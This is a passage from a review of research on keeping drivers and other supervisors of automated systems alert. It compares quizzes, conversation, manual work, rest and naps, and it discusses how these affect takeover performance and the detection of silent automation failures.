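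An earlier experiment by the same research group suggested that timing explained Saxby's result. In 2012, Neubauer, Matthews and Saxby sent general-knowledge questions by text message to some of their 240 drivers, who replied by text or by voice. Matthews reports that drivers who had used the phone during automation later responded faster to the van than those who had not. After driving by hand, phone users responded more slowly than non-users. This pattern fits the underload account, which predicts that the same activity will help people who have been idle and harm people who have been busy.

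A later test makes timing a less convincing explanation. In *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle* (2023), 180 people made a 45-minute simulated drive with full automation, automatic speed control or no automation. Some played a trivia game or had a phone conversation in two ten-minute bouts. The second bout ended just as everyone took full control, and a van pulled out about two minutes later. The activity was light, came in bouts and ended before the emergency, so those who blame underload would expect it to help. Drivers who did it felt less tired, and those who were steering kept their lane more steadily, but the activity did not make drivers brake faster. Of the 120 who had used some automation, 23 never braked, compared with 3 of the 60 who had driven by hand.

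Drivers read the questions in the 2012 experiment but heard them in the later test. In *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations*, Matthews concludes that responding to texts was stressful but raised alertness, while responding to speech was engaging but did not raise alertness. Multiple-resource theory implies that reading is riskier than listening while a supervisor is watching the road. But the van appeared after the texts had stopped, so reading could no longer interfere with watching, and any extra alertness might have remained. None of these experiments tested whether drivers would notice a silent failure while reading or talking.

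A third explanation is that tired drivers still have enough capacity but are reluctant to use it. *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle* cites a 2002 simulator experiment by Matthews and Desmond in which fatigue harmed manual driving only when the workload was low. If capacity had run out, the harm should have been greatest when the workload was high. An added task might work by prompting drivers to make an effort again. This would fit the steadier steering in the 2023 experiment, but it does not explain why the same drivers were still slow to brake.

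## The case for real work or rest instead

Some researchers would expect an artificial task to leave drivers slow to brake, as it did in the 2023 experiment. On this third view, drowsiness is a symptom of a job that consists only of watching, and a quiz doesn't change the job. The supervisor should instead take back part of the real work, or rest while someone else keeps watch.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) describes turning active controllers into passive monitors as a problematic design choice, especially when society still holds them responsible for the outcome. Real work also has an advantage over a quiz because it directs attention to the system, as when a driver who takes the wheel for ten minutes has to look at the road.

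Handing work back to supervisors makes sense if they have too little to do, whereas rest makes sense if monitoring has worn them out, as resource theorists believe.

### Handing work back

An adaptive system takes on more of the work in busy periods and gives some back in quiet ones. According to *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control*, the aim is to keep the person's workload within a proper range.

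The best evidence for this idea comes from a flight simulation. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had people steer and manage fuel by hand while watching for failures in an automated system that monitored the engines. During the first 40 minutes, they detected few of the failures. One group then took over the engine task for ten minutes. In a second group, only those who had been monitoring poorly took it over, and in control groups it stayed automated throughout. After the task was automated again, the first two groups detected significantly more failures.

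Unlike most of the quiz experiments, this one measured detection, and the improvement outlasted the manual work. However, Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013), in *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, later tested 60 people on the original version of the simulation software and a newer one, and found no significant effect of returning the task to manual control. The participants were split into several small groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Avril, Navarro and colleagues (2020), in *Return to Manual Control After Monitoring Automated Systems*, gave some of their 80 students two manual sessions during 90 minutes with the newer software. The manual sessions affected how long the students looked at the automated task, but looking time doesn't show whether they noticed failures.

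Wu, Kihara and colleagues (2019) ran the closest test in a car, reported in *Effects of scheduled manual driving on drowsiness*. They put 115 people aged 20 to 70 in a simulated automated car for 31 minutes. Some had the automation on throughout, while others drove by hand for ten minutes of the trip. Ten minutes after the manual period ended, the car issued a takeover request shortly before a possible collision.

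By then, the manual driving no longer had a significant effect on drowsiness, measured by either KSS ratings or blink duration. It made no significant difference to younger drivers' responses, but older drivers who had driven manually were slower to steer and brake. Wu and colleagues recommend sparing older drivers unnecessary switches between manual and automated driving.

Manual driving may well have made people more alert while they were doing it, as earlier research had suggested. But if ten minutes of it keeps a driver alert for less than ten minutes afterwards, a driver who relied on it would have to drive manually more than half the time. Shorter, more frequent periods might be more efficient, but this experiment tested only one schedule.

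The flight and car results may differ because the people in the flight simulation took over the same task whose failures they later had to spot. Doing it by hand could have reminded them what a failure looks like, which would help even if they were no more alert. The drivers didn't have to spot failures, because the car told them when to take over. If this explanation is right, handing work back should help most with failures the automation doesn't announce, and only when the supervisor gets back the part of the job that might fail.

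### Harder steering compared with trivia

*Effectiveness of Workload-Based Drowsy Driving Countermeasures* (Rayes, Short and colleagues, 2019) compared extra driving work with an artificial task. Thirty rested drivers drove a simulator for three hours while the researchers tracked how far their eyelids had closed. When a driver became drowsy, the simulator either made steering more demanding, started a trivia game or played music for a fixed time.

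| Response to a drowsy episode | How often drivers became alert again |
|---|---|
| Harder steering | 98% |
| Trivia game | 87% |
| Music | 68% |

Rayes and colleagues judged harder steering and trivia equally effective, and music less so. This counts against the strong form of the third view, since trivia, an invented task, worked about as well as more of the real task, steering. It also supports the idea that drowsy people need to respond to something, not just listen.

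But these drivers were steering throughout, so the game added to real work. A supervisor in an automated car has no steering task to make harder unless the automation first returns control. Eyelid closure also measures only whether a driver looks awake. Some drowsy episodes would probably have ended without help, and a comparison with music cannot show how many.

### Rest breaks

Helton and Russell's second experiment on interruptions directly compared rest with other changes of activity. The table shows how students' performance on the oval task changed from just before the interruption to just after it.

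| Interruption | Change in sensitivity (A′) | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | +0.053 | −12 ms |
| Remembering letters | +0.024 | +4 ms |
| Watching for a letter | +0.004 | +25 ms |
| Remembering positions | −0.011 | +18 ms |
| None | −0.043 | +41 ms |

Only rest significantly improved either measure. Resource theory had predicted that rest would help most, remembering letters second and continuing the oval task least, because of the tasks, remembering letters draws least on the resources the oval task needs. The underload account does not easily explain this order, since watching a countdown seems unlikely to be more stimulating than playing a memory game. Helton and Russell concede that resting students may have daydreamed, which could have relieved the monotony.

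The countdown also told the students how much rest they had left. Helton and Russell warn that a break of unknown length can itself become a monitoring task, because people keep waiting for it to end. A Level 3 driver's break from monitoring may not be a complete rest for this reason, since a takeover request could come at any moment.

Breaks in real jobs have mixed effects. *Give me a break!*, a 2022 meta-analysis of breaks shorter than ten minutes, found that they made people more energetic and less tired. They improved performance on clerical and creative work but not on mentally demanding tasks. Longer breaks improved performance more.

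The benefits of a break also fade. *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement* (2022) compared a 15-minute rest with exercise in the middle of a long attention task. Both sped up responses immediately, but the benefit of rest was gone by the end of the session. Earlier work by the same group found no significant benefit from a five-minute rest. Performance tends to fall more steeply after longer breaks, so lengthening them does not fully solve the problem. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a 2022 review, recommends a break after every two hours of continuous work, but reports that attention improves only for the first half-hour back. A controller on that schedule would work most of each stint without the benefit of the last break.

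### Why a quiz cannot replace sleep

The need for sleep builds up while a person is awake, and only sleep reduces it. A quiz can hide that need for a time, but when it ends, the person has been awake longer and needs sleep slightly more. By contrast, a change of activity can remove the cause of passive fatigue.

In experiments with music, an open window and rumble strips, stimulation relieved drivers' sleepiness only briefly, if at all. *In-car countermeasures open window and music revisited on the real road* (2012) reports a study in which 16 people drove on a motorway by day and by night, with ten-minute spells of music or with the window open by two centimetres. Another eight drove without either. Music made drivers somewhat less sleepy, as measured by their own ratings and by blink duration, but the effect was small compared with those of night driving and hours at the wheel. The open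 window had no effect, and neither measure had a significant effect after the ten minutes ended. *Driver fatigue*, a review by the British accident prevention charity RoSPA, cites a 2008 simulator study in which driving over a rumble strip roused sleepy drivers for five minutes at most.

Music did not solve the problem for supervisors either. The third group tested by Flynn-Evans and colleagues listened to music, and its members averaged 5.8 slow rolling eye movements, a sign of approaching sleep, while supervising the car and 0.8 while driving it. In the second group, people who usually slept less had more of these eye movements when they supervised, but not when they drove. This fits the team's view that driving by hand masks a lack of sleep.

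Neither a quiz nor ordinary rest makes up for lost sleep. Horne and Reyner (1996), in *Counteracting driver sleepiness*, gave ten sleepy people a 30-minute break between two hour-long simulated drives. On different days, the break included a nap of under 15 minutes, coffee with 150 mg of caffeine or decaffeinated coffee. The nap and the caffeine reduced sleepiness and driving errors, but the break with decaffeinated coffee did not help. Caffeine worked more consistently because some people napped better than others. In *The effects of rest breaks on driver fatigue*, a nap also reduced sleepiness more than an active break did. A supervisor on a night shift therefore needs a break long enough for a nap.

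A secondary task could even make a sleepy supervisor less safe by masking the feeling of sleepiness that would otherwise warn them. Horne and Reyner's drivers knew they were sleepy before their driving deteriorated. But Watling (2016), in *Self regulation of Driving Cessation*, notes that social contact and the demands of a task can change how sleepy people say they feel.

A secondary task that doesn't keep supervisors awake might still help determine when they need relief. In *A comparison of three subsidiary tasks used as driver drowsiness countermeasures*, none of the tasks kept people awake at night, but people's answers helped reveal who was drowsy. Models that combined the number of correct responses over six minutes with variation in heart rate misclassified as few as 3% of cases with the hearing task and 8% with the visual one.

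### Replies in defence of a light task

Supporters of added activity can answer that real work is not always available. Some systems are too fast or too complex for a person to operate by hand, and in others manual control is less safe than the automation. The results for older drivers in Wu and colleagues' experiment also suggest that handing over control can itself do harm. Employers can sometimes redesign the job, for example by giving train drivers new roles or adding duties to air traffic monitoring, but car owners cannot.

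Rest also has a practical problem, because someone still has to watch the automation. A control room can call in a colleague, who then needs time to learn what is going on. A lone driver has to stop, which may not be an option in Chan and Atchley's example of a military convoy under hostile conditions.

A spoken task needs no second person and no change to the automation. Chan and Atchley tested one on 12 rested students, who each drove a simulator for 90 minutes on three occasions. The students heard 20-second stories and had 30 seconds to retell each one. When the stories came only in the last ten minutes, variation in lane position fell from 1.61 to 1.34 feet, and drivers strayed out of the lane an average of 3.25 times, down from 6.75.

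The task had a downside. When students retold stories for about four minutes in every ten throughout the drive, they ended up 109 feet behind the car ahead, compared with 123 feet when they told stories only at the end. With no stories, the gap was 118 feet, which did not differ significantly from either. The students were also steering, so the experiment doesn't show how much the task would impair someone watching for a silent failure. The reply is strongest for a supervisor who is rested and works alone, because that person doesn't need sleep and has no one to take over.

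### What a fair comparison would need

*Boredom in the Workplace* (2016), a review of research on boredom among supervisors, concludes that better system and task design could reduce it, but that other remedies still need testing. The experiments described here cannot show whether a quiz, manual work or rest works best, because they differ in almost everything else: some participants steered a car, some supervised one and some watched shapes on a screen.

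A fair test would randomly assign people to each remedy, or to none, and give them all the same automation and failure. It would test takeover requests and silent failures separately, since a remedy might help with one and not the other. It would also test rested and sleep-deprived people in separate groups.

Time on task is harder to equalize. Suppose the automation fails after an hour, and one supervisor has had a ten-minute break. That supervisor has monitored for only 50 minutes, so a faster response might be due to the break or to the shorter time spent monitoring. Adding a group whose automation fails after 50 minutes of monitoring without a break would separate the two explanations.

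A fair comparison also requires the failure to come at the same point relative to each remedy. Researchers mostly measured the benefit of trivia while people were playing, but Wu and colleagues tested manual driving ten minutes after it ended. Trivia would probably fail that test too, since its benefit stopped with the game in the 2008 and 2009 experiments. Testing only during the remedy would also be unfair, because a person who is already driving has nothing to take over and a person on a break is not watching. The best solution would be to let failures occur at any time and score the whole watch, including mistakes made while driving by hand and failures missed by the colleague who covers the break.

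## Whether drivers kept awake also take over faster

Supporters of added activity in automated cars claim that a light task keeps drivers awake, and that drivers who stay awake respond faster or better when the automation hands back control. These claims need separate evidence, because a loud alarm may get a drowsy driver to respond almost as quickly as an alert one, and a busy driver has to drop the activity before doing anything else.

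In *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) draw on 143 papers from 2016 to 2024 and conclude that secondary activities generally lengthen takeover time, especially complex ones. They add that moderate activity can help drivers who are already tired or have watched passively for a long time, and that researchers still disagree about the overall effect. The length of the drive probably explains part of the disagreement. An activity can only slow rested drivers who take over after five minutes, because they are not yet drowsy.

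### Activity and drowsiness

*Highly automated driving*, by Weinbeer, Baur and colleagues, summarizes an early test that Schömig and colleagues ran in 2015. Schömig's team estimated drowsiness in real time from drivers' eyelid movements. Drivers who answered quiz questions in a simulated automated car stayed about as drowsy as they were at the start, while those with nothing to do and those who drove by hand grew drowsier. The researchers could not test the takeover results statistically, but they guessed from the raw results that 12 seconds might be enough for even a very drowsy driver to take over.

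Reading and watching films also help keep drivers awake, at least among students. For *Distraction Becomes Engagement in Automated Driving* (2015), Miller, Sun and colleagues put 48 people aged 18 to 24 in a simulator for 40 minutes. The drive included three automated stretches of eight and a half minutes. Each person spent one reading a novel on a tablet, one watching an animated film and one supervising the car, in varying order. The researchers counted a driver as drowsy after two yawns or an eye closure of more than five seconds.

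Few people looked drowsy in the first stretch. By the third, 13 of the 16 supervisors did, compared with 3 of the 32 people who were reading or watching. Miller and colleagues give overall rates of 27% for supervising and 6% for the other activities, but their counts for the three stretches come to 54% and 5%. The benefit was therefore probably larger than the published summary suggests.

Secondary activity may not keep older drivers alert. Wu, Kihara and colleagues (2020), in *Age-related differences in effects of non-driving related tasks on takeover performance*, tested younger, middle-aged and older people in a simulated Level 3 car for about 30 minutes. The drivers did nothing, watched a video, or switched between a video and a game. Both activities kept the younger drivers from growing drowsy, as measured by KSS ratings and blink duration. Neither affected drowsiness in the older drivers,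 and the middle-aged drivers fell in between.

In *The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue*, Coyne, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared 50 idle minutes of simulated automated driving with automated driving during an n-back task, in which people compare each item with one presented a few steps earlier. Fatigue was clearly higher after the idle drive. About 80% of participants showed signs of sleepiness, and almost half had to make an effort to stay awake. In his doctoral thesis, *Merging psychology and technology*, Coyne (2025) also pooled earlier experiments and found that added tasks raise physiological arousal in automated driving.

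However, keeping people awake is not enough to make an n-back task suitable for a supervisor. The task loads memory continuously, and continuous memory load made monitoring worse in Helton and Russell's experiments.

Coyne also found that fatigue in a long automated drive comes in peaks with brief recoveries between them. Most of the takeover experiments issue a single request at a fixed time, so it may reach one driver at a peak and another during a recovery. In a small sample, such chance differences can hide a real effect of the activity.

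### Does drowsiness slow the response to an alarm?

If added activity speeds takeovers by preventing drowsiness, drowsy drivers should be slower to take over than alert ones. Weinbeer and colleagues tested this on a German motorway with 31 Audi employees. Each participant sat on the left of a right-hand-drive car, behind a dummy steering wheel and pedals, while an investigator behind a curtain drove. Two raters in the back seat judged how drowsy the participant was and triggered takeover requests accordingly. To bring on drowsiness, the researchers asked participants to avoid caffeine and played relaxing music.

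Nearly two thirds of the participants became extremely drowsy, meaning they closed their eyes for at least four seconds or dozed off. Nine people received takeover requests when alert, when drowsy and when extremely drowsy. They put their hands on the wheel after an average of 1.74 seconds when alert and 1.49 seconds in both drowsy states, but the difference was not statistically significant.

On this evidence, keeping drivers awake can do little to make them take the wheel faster. But the takeover was very simple. Participants saw brake lights on small displays and had to turn a dummy wheel to the left, so the experiment could not show how well they would have handled a real car. Drowsiness may harm the quality of a takeover more than its speed. The tired drivers in the Braunschweig simulator also reached for the wheel quickly but took much longer to check the mirror and the speedometer.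 In a 2016 simulator experiment that Weinbeer and colleagues describe, drowsiness did not delay the driver's intervention or bring the car closer to a collision, but it did affect the sideways acceleration after the takeover.

Results from longer drives are mixed. *Effect of prolonged periods of conditionally automated driving* (2019) compared drivers in a condition that encouraged fatigue with drivers who stayed alert through activities of their own. After 60 minutes, takeovers were no worse in the fatigue condition. In *Effects of Task-Induced Fatigue in Prolonged Conditional Automated Driving*, however, takeovers after 50 minutes were worse when drivers had been doing a monotonous task. A dull task may be worse than free time, since it occupies people without interesting them.

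### Does activity improve the takeover?

In the experiment by Miller and colleagues, a voice and a visual countdown prompted drivers to take over by pressing a button on the steering wheel within five seconds. In the third stretch, the supervisors, who were the drowsiest group, took over soonest. They pressed the button after 3.74 seconds on average, compared with 4.72 for readers and 4.77 for film viewers. The activities made no significant difference to this time in the first two stretches.

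The delay did not lead to worse driving. Shortly after each takeover, another car cut in or pedestrians walked into the road, and the three groups reacted about equally fast and kept similar distances. Miller and colleagues suspect that the test was too easy, because five seconds is enough to put down a tablet and look up. Readers and viewers also knew how much time they had left, and some may have used that time before taking over.

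Wu and colleagues set a harder test, in which drivers had to change lanes by hand to avoid a collision. Younger drivers who had watched a video or played a game did as well as those who had been idle, or better. Older drivers did worse after either activity, particularly if they had been switching between the two. The activities had not made them any less drowsy, so nothing offset the harm from the interruption. Wu and colleagues conclude that their results do not support recommending such activities to drivers in general.

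In the trivia and phone experiment with 180 drivers, both activities left drivers less tired but no quicker to brake, which is the clearest evidence that drivers can feel more alert without responding faster. Neubauer, Matthews and Saxby (2014) first reported the experiment in *Fatigue In The Automated Vehicle*, where they suggest that any gain in alertness may not last. The fuller account, *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle*, adds that automation slowed braking compared with manual driving but did not make drivers feel more tired, and that drivers' self-reported tiredness did not predict how fast they braked. In all, 118 of the 180 drivers hit the van, at similar rates with and without an added activity.

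The same paper mentions a simulator study in which the opposite happened. Drivers used a touchscreen for either a quiz or a monotonous monitoring task, then had to take over because of a crashed car in their lane. The quiz group started braking sooner, although they felt just as sleepy as the monitoring group. The study had no idle group for comparison, so it is hard to know whether the quiz sped up braking or the monitoring task slowed it. Self-rated sleepiness was a poor guide to how drivers responded, as it was in the trivia and phone experiment.

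### Conversation with a voice assistant

The experiment by Mahajan and colleagues produced the most favourable result for the remedy. Twenty-four people each made two half-hour simulator drives, one with a voice assistant and one without, and each drive was automated for about 25 minutes. An experimenter played the assistant's recorded messages to suit the situation and the driver's replies. The assistant talked about the route, speed limits and places to rest, read out reminders and offered music. A new exchange began at least every three minutes and usually lasted 30 to 60 seconds. None began in the last minute before the takeover request.

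Drivers were almost equally sleepy before the two drives. Just before the takeover, their average KSS rating was 5.50 with the assistant and 6.83 without it. Six drivers nodded off without the assistant, and none did with it. The takeover request visibly startled those six. Drivers' pupils were also slightly wider with the assistant, a sign of alertness, but the length and frequency of their blinks did not differ significantly.

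Mahajan and colleagues measured takeover time from the end of the spoken request until the driver had both hands on the wheel, feet on the pedals and eyes on the road. They analysed it with a model of the form

ln T = βx + other factors + ε,

where T is the takeover time, x is 1 with the assistant and 0 without it, and ε is random variation. The estimate for β was −0.5. Since e^(−0.5) is 0.61, the model multiplies the takeover time by 0.61, which makes it 39% shorter. A driver who would otherwise need five seconds would need about three.

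The paper's abstract puts this differently, as a 39% higher likelihood of a timely takeover. That is a different quantity, and it depends on how much time the driver has. The model assumes that the share of drivers who are ready by time t is

F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/s)^4.1],

where s sets the typical takeover time and the assistant multiplies it by 0.61. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the drivers without an assistant are ready within five seconds. The model then predicts:

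| Time available | Ready without the assistant | Ready with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 24% | 88% |
| 5 seconds | 50% | over 99% |
| 8 seconds | 99% | almost 100% |

The assistant would make a large difference to the chance of success when time is short and almost none when the car gives eight seconds' notice, so no single percentage can describe its effect.

The estimate is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.203 and a 95% confidence interval of about −0.90 to −0.10, which corresponds to a 10% to 59% reduction in takeover time. The model has twelve parameters, which is many for a sample of 24 drivers. It also holds constant how long drivers looked at the road, mirrors and signs, although the assistant's messages were meant to change where they looked. The coefficient therefore excludes any benefit that came from longer looks at the road.

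There are also two problems with attributing the faster takeovers to alertness. Drivers gave the KSS rating from memory, after taking over and driving by hand for about five minutes. Mahajan and colleagues waited to avoid waking drivers with the question, but someone who remembers a lively drive may also remember feeling more awake. The observations of drivers nodding off are stronger evidence, but the experimenter who recorded them knew which drive had the assistant.

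The more serious problem is that the assistant mentioned a pedestrian crossing and a new speed limit a few minutes before the takeover request, and it could ask drivers to "be engaged in the drive". Drivers without the assistant had no such notice. They may have been slower because they were sleepy, unprepared, or both. Comparing an assistant that only chats with one that only announces the crossing would help separate these explanations.

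The takeover was also easy. Drivers came to roadworks beside the lane, which they did not have to steer around, and then a red light. The experiment is good evidence that a driver who has been talking to such an assistant gets ready sooner, but it provides little evidence about how that driver would handle an emergency.

### Activities that drivers choose themselves

Laboratory tasks may also be less absorbing than what people do in their own cars. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks*, tested this with 32 people in a simulated Level 3 car. In some trials the researchers assigned one activity, and in others drivers could choose among several and switch as they liked. The table gives medians, and the first two measures cover the 20 seconds before the takeover request.

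| Measure | Set activity | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at traffic | 1 | 0 |
| Share of looks directed at the activity | 95% | 100% |
| Trust in the automation (maximum 100) | 71 | 78 |
| Felt readiness to take over (maximum 100) | 62 | 52 |

Drivers who chose for themselves were more absorbed and felt less ready to take over. The link between absorption and reaction time was about the same in both kinds of trial, but greater absorption was more strongly linked to sharp sideways movement after the takeover when drivers had a free choice. The link between absorption and collisions also differed.

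This experiment had no idle group, so it does not show whether letting drivers choose their activity is better or worse than giving them nothing to do. It does suggest that takeover experiments that assign a quiz or film may underestimate how much attention drivers would take off the road in everyday driving, and that measuring only takeover time may miss the consequences.

### Failures that no alarm announces

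In all of these takeover experiments, either something told the driver to take over or the driver already had control when the emergency came. In a silent failure, the driver has to notice the failure first. DEKRA, the German vehicle inspection company, tested both situations with the Technical University of Dresden and describes the test in *Multitasking Has Its Limits* (2022). Thirty-six people rode in a real car that drove itself around a test track at up to 50 km/h, with a safety driver on board. Some only monitored the car, while others also did a visually demanding task on a fixed tablet.

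After several uneventful laps, an experimenter in the back seat began to trigger faults. One was a false alarm, in which the car signaled for a takeover when nothing was wrong. The other three were silent failures: the car drove over the line at a stop sign, drifted slowly into the opposite lane, or swerved to avoid an obstacle that wasn't there.

Everyone took over successfully after the false alarm, with or without the tablet. In the silent failures, 58% to 89% of the tablet group failed to make the right manoeuvre in time, depending on the scenario, compared with 24% to 61% of those who only monitored. The tablet roughly doubled the number of failures in every scenario.

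Kusch and Frank (2023), in *Aufgabeneinflüsse auf die Übernahme aus hochautomatisierter Fahrt*, a report on how tasks affect takeovers, give more detail on what appears to be the same trial, though they count 37 drivers. The tablet task was to plan delivery routes. When an alarm gave drivers ten seconds, they took over in time whether or not they had been planning. The task did the most harm when the automation failed silently and the failure was visible only as a gradual change. In those cases it raised the risk of a late takeover by 150%, and many of these drivers did not respond at all, because they had not noticed that anything was wrong.

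Kusch and Frank also report how demanding the drivers found the drive, on a scale from 0 to 200 on which 100 is ideal. The average was 118 with the task and 81 without it, so drivers with the task felt slightly overloaded and those without it felt slightly underloaded. The drivers with the task did much worse in the silent failures, probably because it drew their eyes to the tablet. Distance from the ideal workload alone would not explain this difference, because both groups were about equally far from it. However, the scale has no published norms, so a score of 118 may not be as close to the ideal as it looks.

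### Why the two tests can disagree

To deal with a silent failure, a driver must notice it and then respond in time. Roughly,

P(success) = P(notices in time) × P(responds in time after noticing).

With an alarm, drivers almost always notice that they need to take over, so a test that uses one measures little more than how they respond. An activity can improve that response by keeping drivers awake, while also making them less likely to notice a problem on their own because it draws their attention away from the road.

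Suppose an idle driver has a 60% chance of noticing a failure and then a 90% chance of responding in time. An activity changes these to 40% and 98%. These figures are invented, but they show how the same activity can pass one test and fail the other:

| | Idle driver | Driver with the activity |
|---|---|---|
| Success with an alarm | 90% | 98% |
| Success without an alarm | 54% | 39% |

In a French simulator experiment, the number of collisions depended heavily on the alarm. Gallouin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Takeover performance according to the level of disengagement during automated driving*, had 40 people face 16 motorway emergencies each, with about four seconds to avoid a crash. Each row of the table covers about 160 emergencies.

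| What the driver was doing | Takeover request? | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | No | 48 |
| Watching the road | Yes | 24 |
| Playing a word game on a tablet | Yes | 27 |
| Reclining with eyes closed | Yes | 40 |

The takeover request halved the number of collisions among drivers who were watching the road. Playing a game added little risk as long as there was a request, and the players crashed much less often than drivers who watched the road without one. Reclining was riskier than playing, which fits the idea that an activity is better than dozing. But each drive lasted only a few minutes, so most of these drivers were probably not drowsy, and those who reclined also had to reach further for the wheel. Nobody played the game without a request, so the experiment does not cover the situation that caused the most trouble on the test track.

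The distinction also matters under German law, which DEKRA says requires a Level 3 driver to take over both on request and on realizing that the conditions for using the automation no longer hold. An activity that passes the test with an alarm is compatible with the first duty but may make the second hard to meet. Thomas Wagner, a traffic psychologist at DEKRA, concludes that regulators should approve only systems that never require a driver to take over suddenly. DEKRA also notes that less than a tenth of the published research deals with failures caused by a system fault. The problem is greater at Level 2, because the driver is responsible for noticing every failure.

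The test-track result is strong evidence against giving a Level 2 driver a tablet, but weaker evidence against light activity in general. Planning routes on a screen occupies the driver's eyes and much of their attention, and a few laps of a track are unlikely to make a rested person very drowsy. The trial therefore compared distracted drivers with mildly bored ones, but the case for added activity concerns drivers who are close to falling asleep. A driver whose eyes are shut will almost certainly not see the car drift out of its lane, so a spoken task that keeps drivers' eyes open could help them notice a failure as well as respond to it. Graded listening tasks and a conversational agent tested on a track are closer to this kind of activity than a tablet is. The decisive experiment would stage a silent failure late in a long, dull drive, with some drivers talking and others left to grow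 drowsy.

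## How much activity is too much

A spoken task can keep a driver's eyes open but take so much attention that the driver misses a failure. If the inverted U is right, some amount of activity does more good than harm, and that amount depends on how much the supervisor already has to do. Writing the curve as an equation shows what it predicts and what evidence would count against it.

### The curve as an equation

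Suppose that watching the system places a demand M on the supervisor and that an added activity places a further demand A. One of the simplest curves with a single peak is

P = B − k(M + A − D)²,

where P is the percentage of failures the supervisor handles in time, D is the ideal total demand, B is performance at that ideal, and k sets how steeply performance falls on either side. Subtracting performance without the activity from performance with it gives

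change in P = kA[2(D − M) − A].

The supervisor's shortfall, D − M, is how far the demand of monitoring alone falls below the ideal. An activity helps if its demand is less than twice the shortfall, and it helps most when its demand equals the shortfall. Any added activity harms a supervisor who has no shortfall.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose D is 50, B is 95% and k is 0.04, and two supervisors take the same quiz, which has a demand of 20. One has become drowsy on an empty motorway, where monitoring has a demand of 20. The other is alert in steady traffic, where monitoring has a demand of 45.

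| Supervisor | Shortfall | Failures handled without the quiz | Failures handled with the quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsy, empty motorway | 30 | 59% | 91% |
| Alert, steady traffic | 5 | 94% | 86% |

The drowsy supervisor would benefit from any activity with a demand below 60, but the alert one would benefit only from activities with a demand below 10. If the model is right, whether an activity is "light" depends on who is doing it and when.

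The equation attributes drowsiness only to low demand, so it doesn't cover someone who is busy but short of sleep. It also uses a single quantity for demand, so it predicts equal harm from a tablet game and a conversation that are equally demanding. Multiple-resource theory implies that the game would do more harm, because it competes with watching the road.

### What would locate the peak

An experiment that compares one activity with none produces two points, which fit countless curves. Three levels of demand are enough to draw a parabola, but almost any three points fit one, so testing whether a parabola is the right shape requires at least four levels.

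The starting level also has to be dull. Drivers who are wide awake may already be near the peak, so every added task will look harmful, but if they are almost asleep and the tasks are easy, every task will look helpful. Judging by the Braunschweig drivers, rested people may need half an hour or more of idle automated driving before they are drowsy enough for a fair test.

Researchers need to measure how people respond to a failure, because people can steer better and be less sleepy without getting better at detecting failures. The kind of failure also matters. In *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), people supervised a simulated car with no added task, during a conversation or during a memory task. The hazard affected the takeover more than the task did, and manoeuvres were longer and more variable for pedestrians than for a crash scene. A level of demand that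 is ideal for one hazard may therefore not be ideal for another.

### Graded tasks in alert drivers

Hwang, Choi and Kim (2024), in *Effects of in-vehicle auditory interactions on takeover performance*, tested more levels of demand than most studies. They put 50 drivers aged 20 to 67 in a simulated Level 2 car, following another car 27 metres ahead at 50 km/h. At a random moment, the car ahead braked suddenly or a pedestrian stepped into the road. There was no alarm, and the driver had about two seconds to avoid a collision. Each driver faced one such emergency with no added task and one during each of six listening or speaking tasks.

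A separate group of 25 people had rated the demand of each task on the NASA-TLX. The table leaves out a number-guessing game, rated 20.1, which Hwang and colleagues dropped from this analysis because its rating fell between their low and moderate groups.

| Added task | Demand rating | Average reaction time | Drivers who avoided a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.88 s | 86% |
| Repeating each number heard (0-back) | 10.9 | 0.88 s | 82% |
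| Listening to an audiobook | 11.0 | 0.91 s | 76% |
| Texting by voice | 28.6 | 1.02 s | 68% |
| Recalling the previous number (1-back) | 34.6 | 0.96 s | 68% |
| Recalling the number before that (2-back) | 57.3 | 0.98 s | 72% |

In the statistical model, the 1-back task slowed reactions by 0.08 seconds, and voice texting and the 2-back task each slowed them by 0.11 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels about a metre and a half in 0.11 seconds. Only the two moderate tasks significantly reduced the odds of avoiding a collision (the ratio of successes to failures), each to about a third of the odds without a task.

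Spoken tasks seem to start slowing alert drivers' reactions at a rating somewhere between 11 and 29. The voice texting result is the most worrying for supporters of added activity, because the task was close to the small talk a voice assistant might offer. Drivers heard questions about their daily lives, such as what they had eaten the night before, and answered with voice commands.

The two easiest tasks had no significant effect, but that doesn't show they are safe. Five fewer drivers avoided a collision with the audiobook than with no task. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of avoiding a collision runs from a decrease of more than 80% to an increase of more than 40%, so 50 drivers were too few to tell whether the audiobook helps or harms.

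The hardest task, the 2-back, did not cause the most collisions. Hwang and colleagues think drivers put less effort into it so they could keep monitoring the road. Of the 17 drivers they interviewed afterwards, 13 reported deliberately paying less attention to the 2-back task and more to the road. Task accuracy also supports this explanation. On the 2-back task, it was about ten percentage points lower during the drive than in practice. On the 1-back task, it fell by less than four points, and that smaller drop could be due to chance. One driver who crashed during the 1-back task said it had not seemed difficult, so they had tried to do it and monitor the road at the same time.

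If this explanation is right, drivers protect themselves only from tasks that feel hard, and the most dangerous activity may be one that seems easy enough to keep doing. But the evidence that the hardest task did less harm is weak. With that task, the 2-back, 36 drivers avoided a collision, compared with 34 for each moderate task. That difference could easily be chance, even though the results were statistically significant for the moderate tasks and not for the hardest one.

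Hwang and colleagues also report that drivers whose performance on the 2-back task slipped were more likely to brake and steer together, which tends to avoid collisions better than braking alone. The odds ratios for this result are as large as 10²⁰, which suggests that the statistical model failed to fit the data. The drop in accuracy is better evidence that drivers put less effort into the task.

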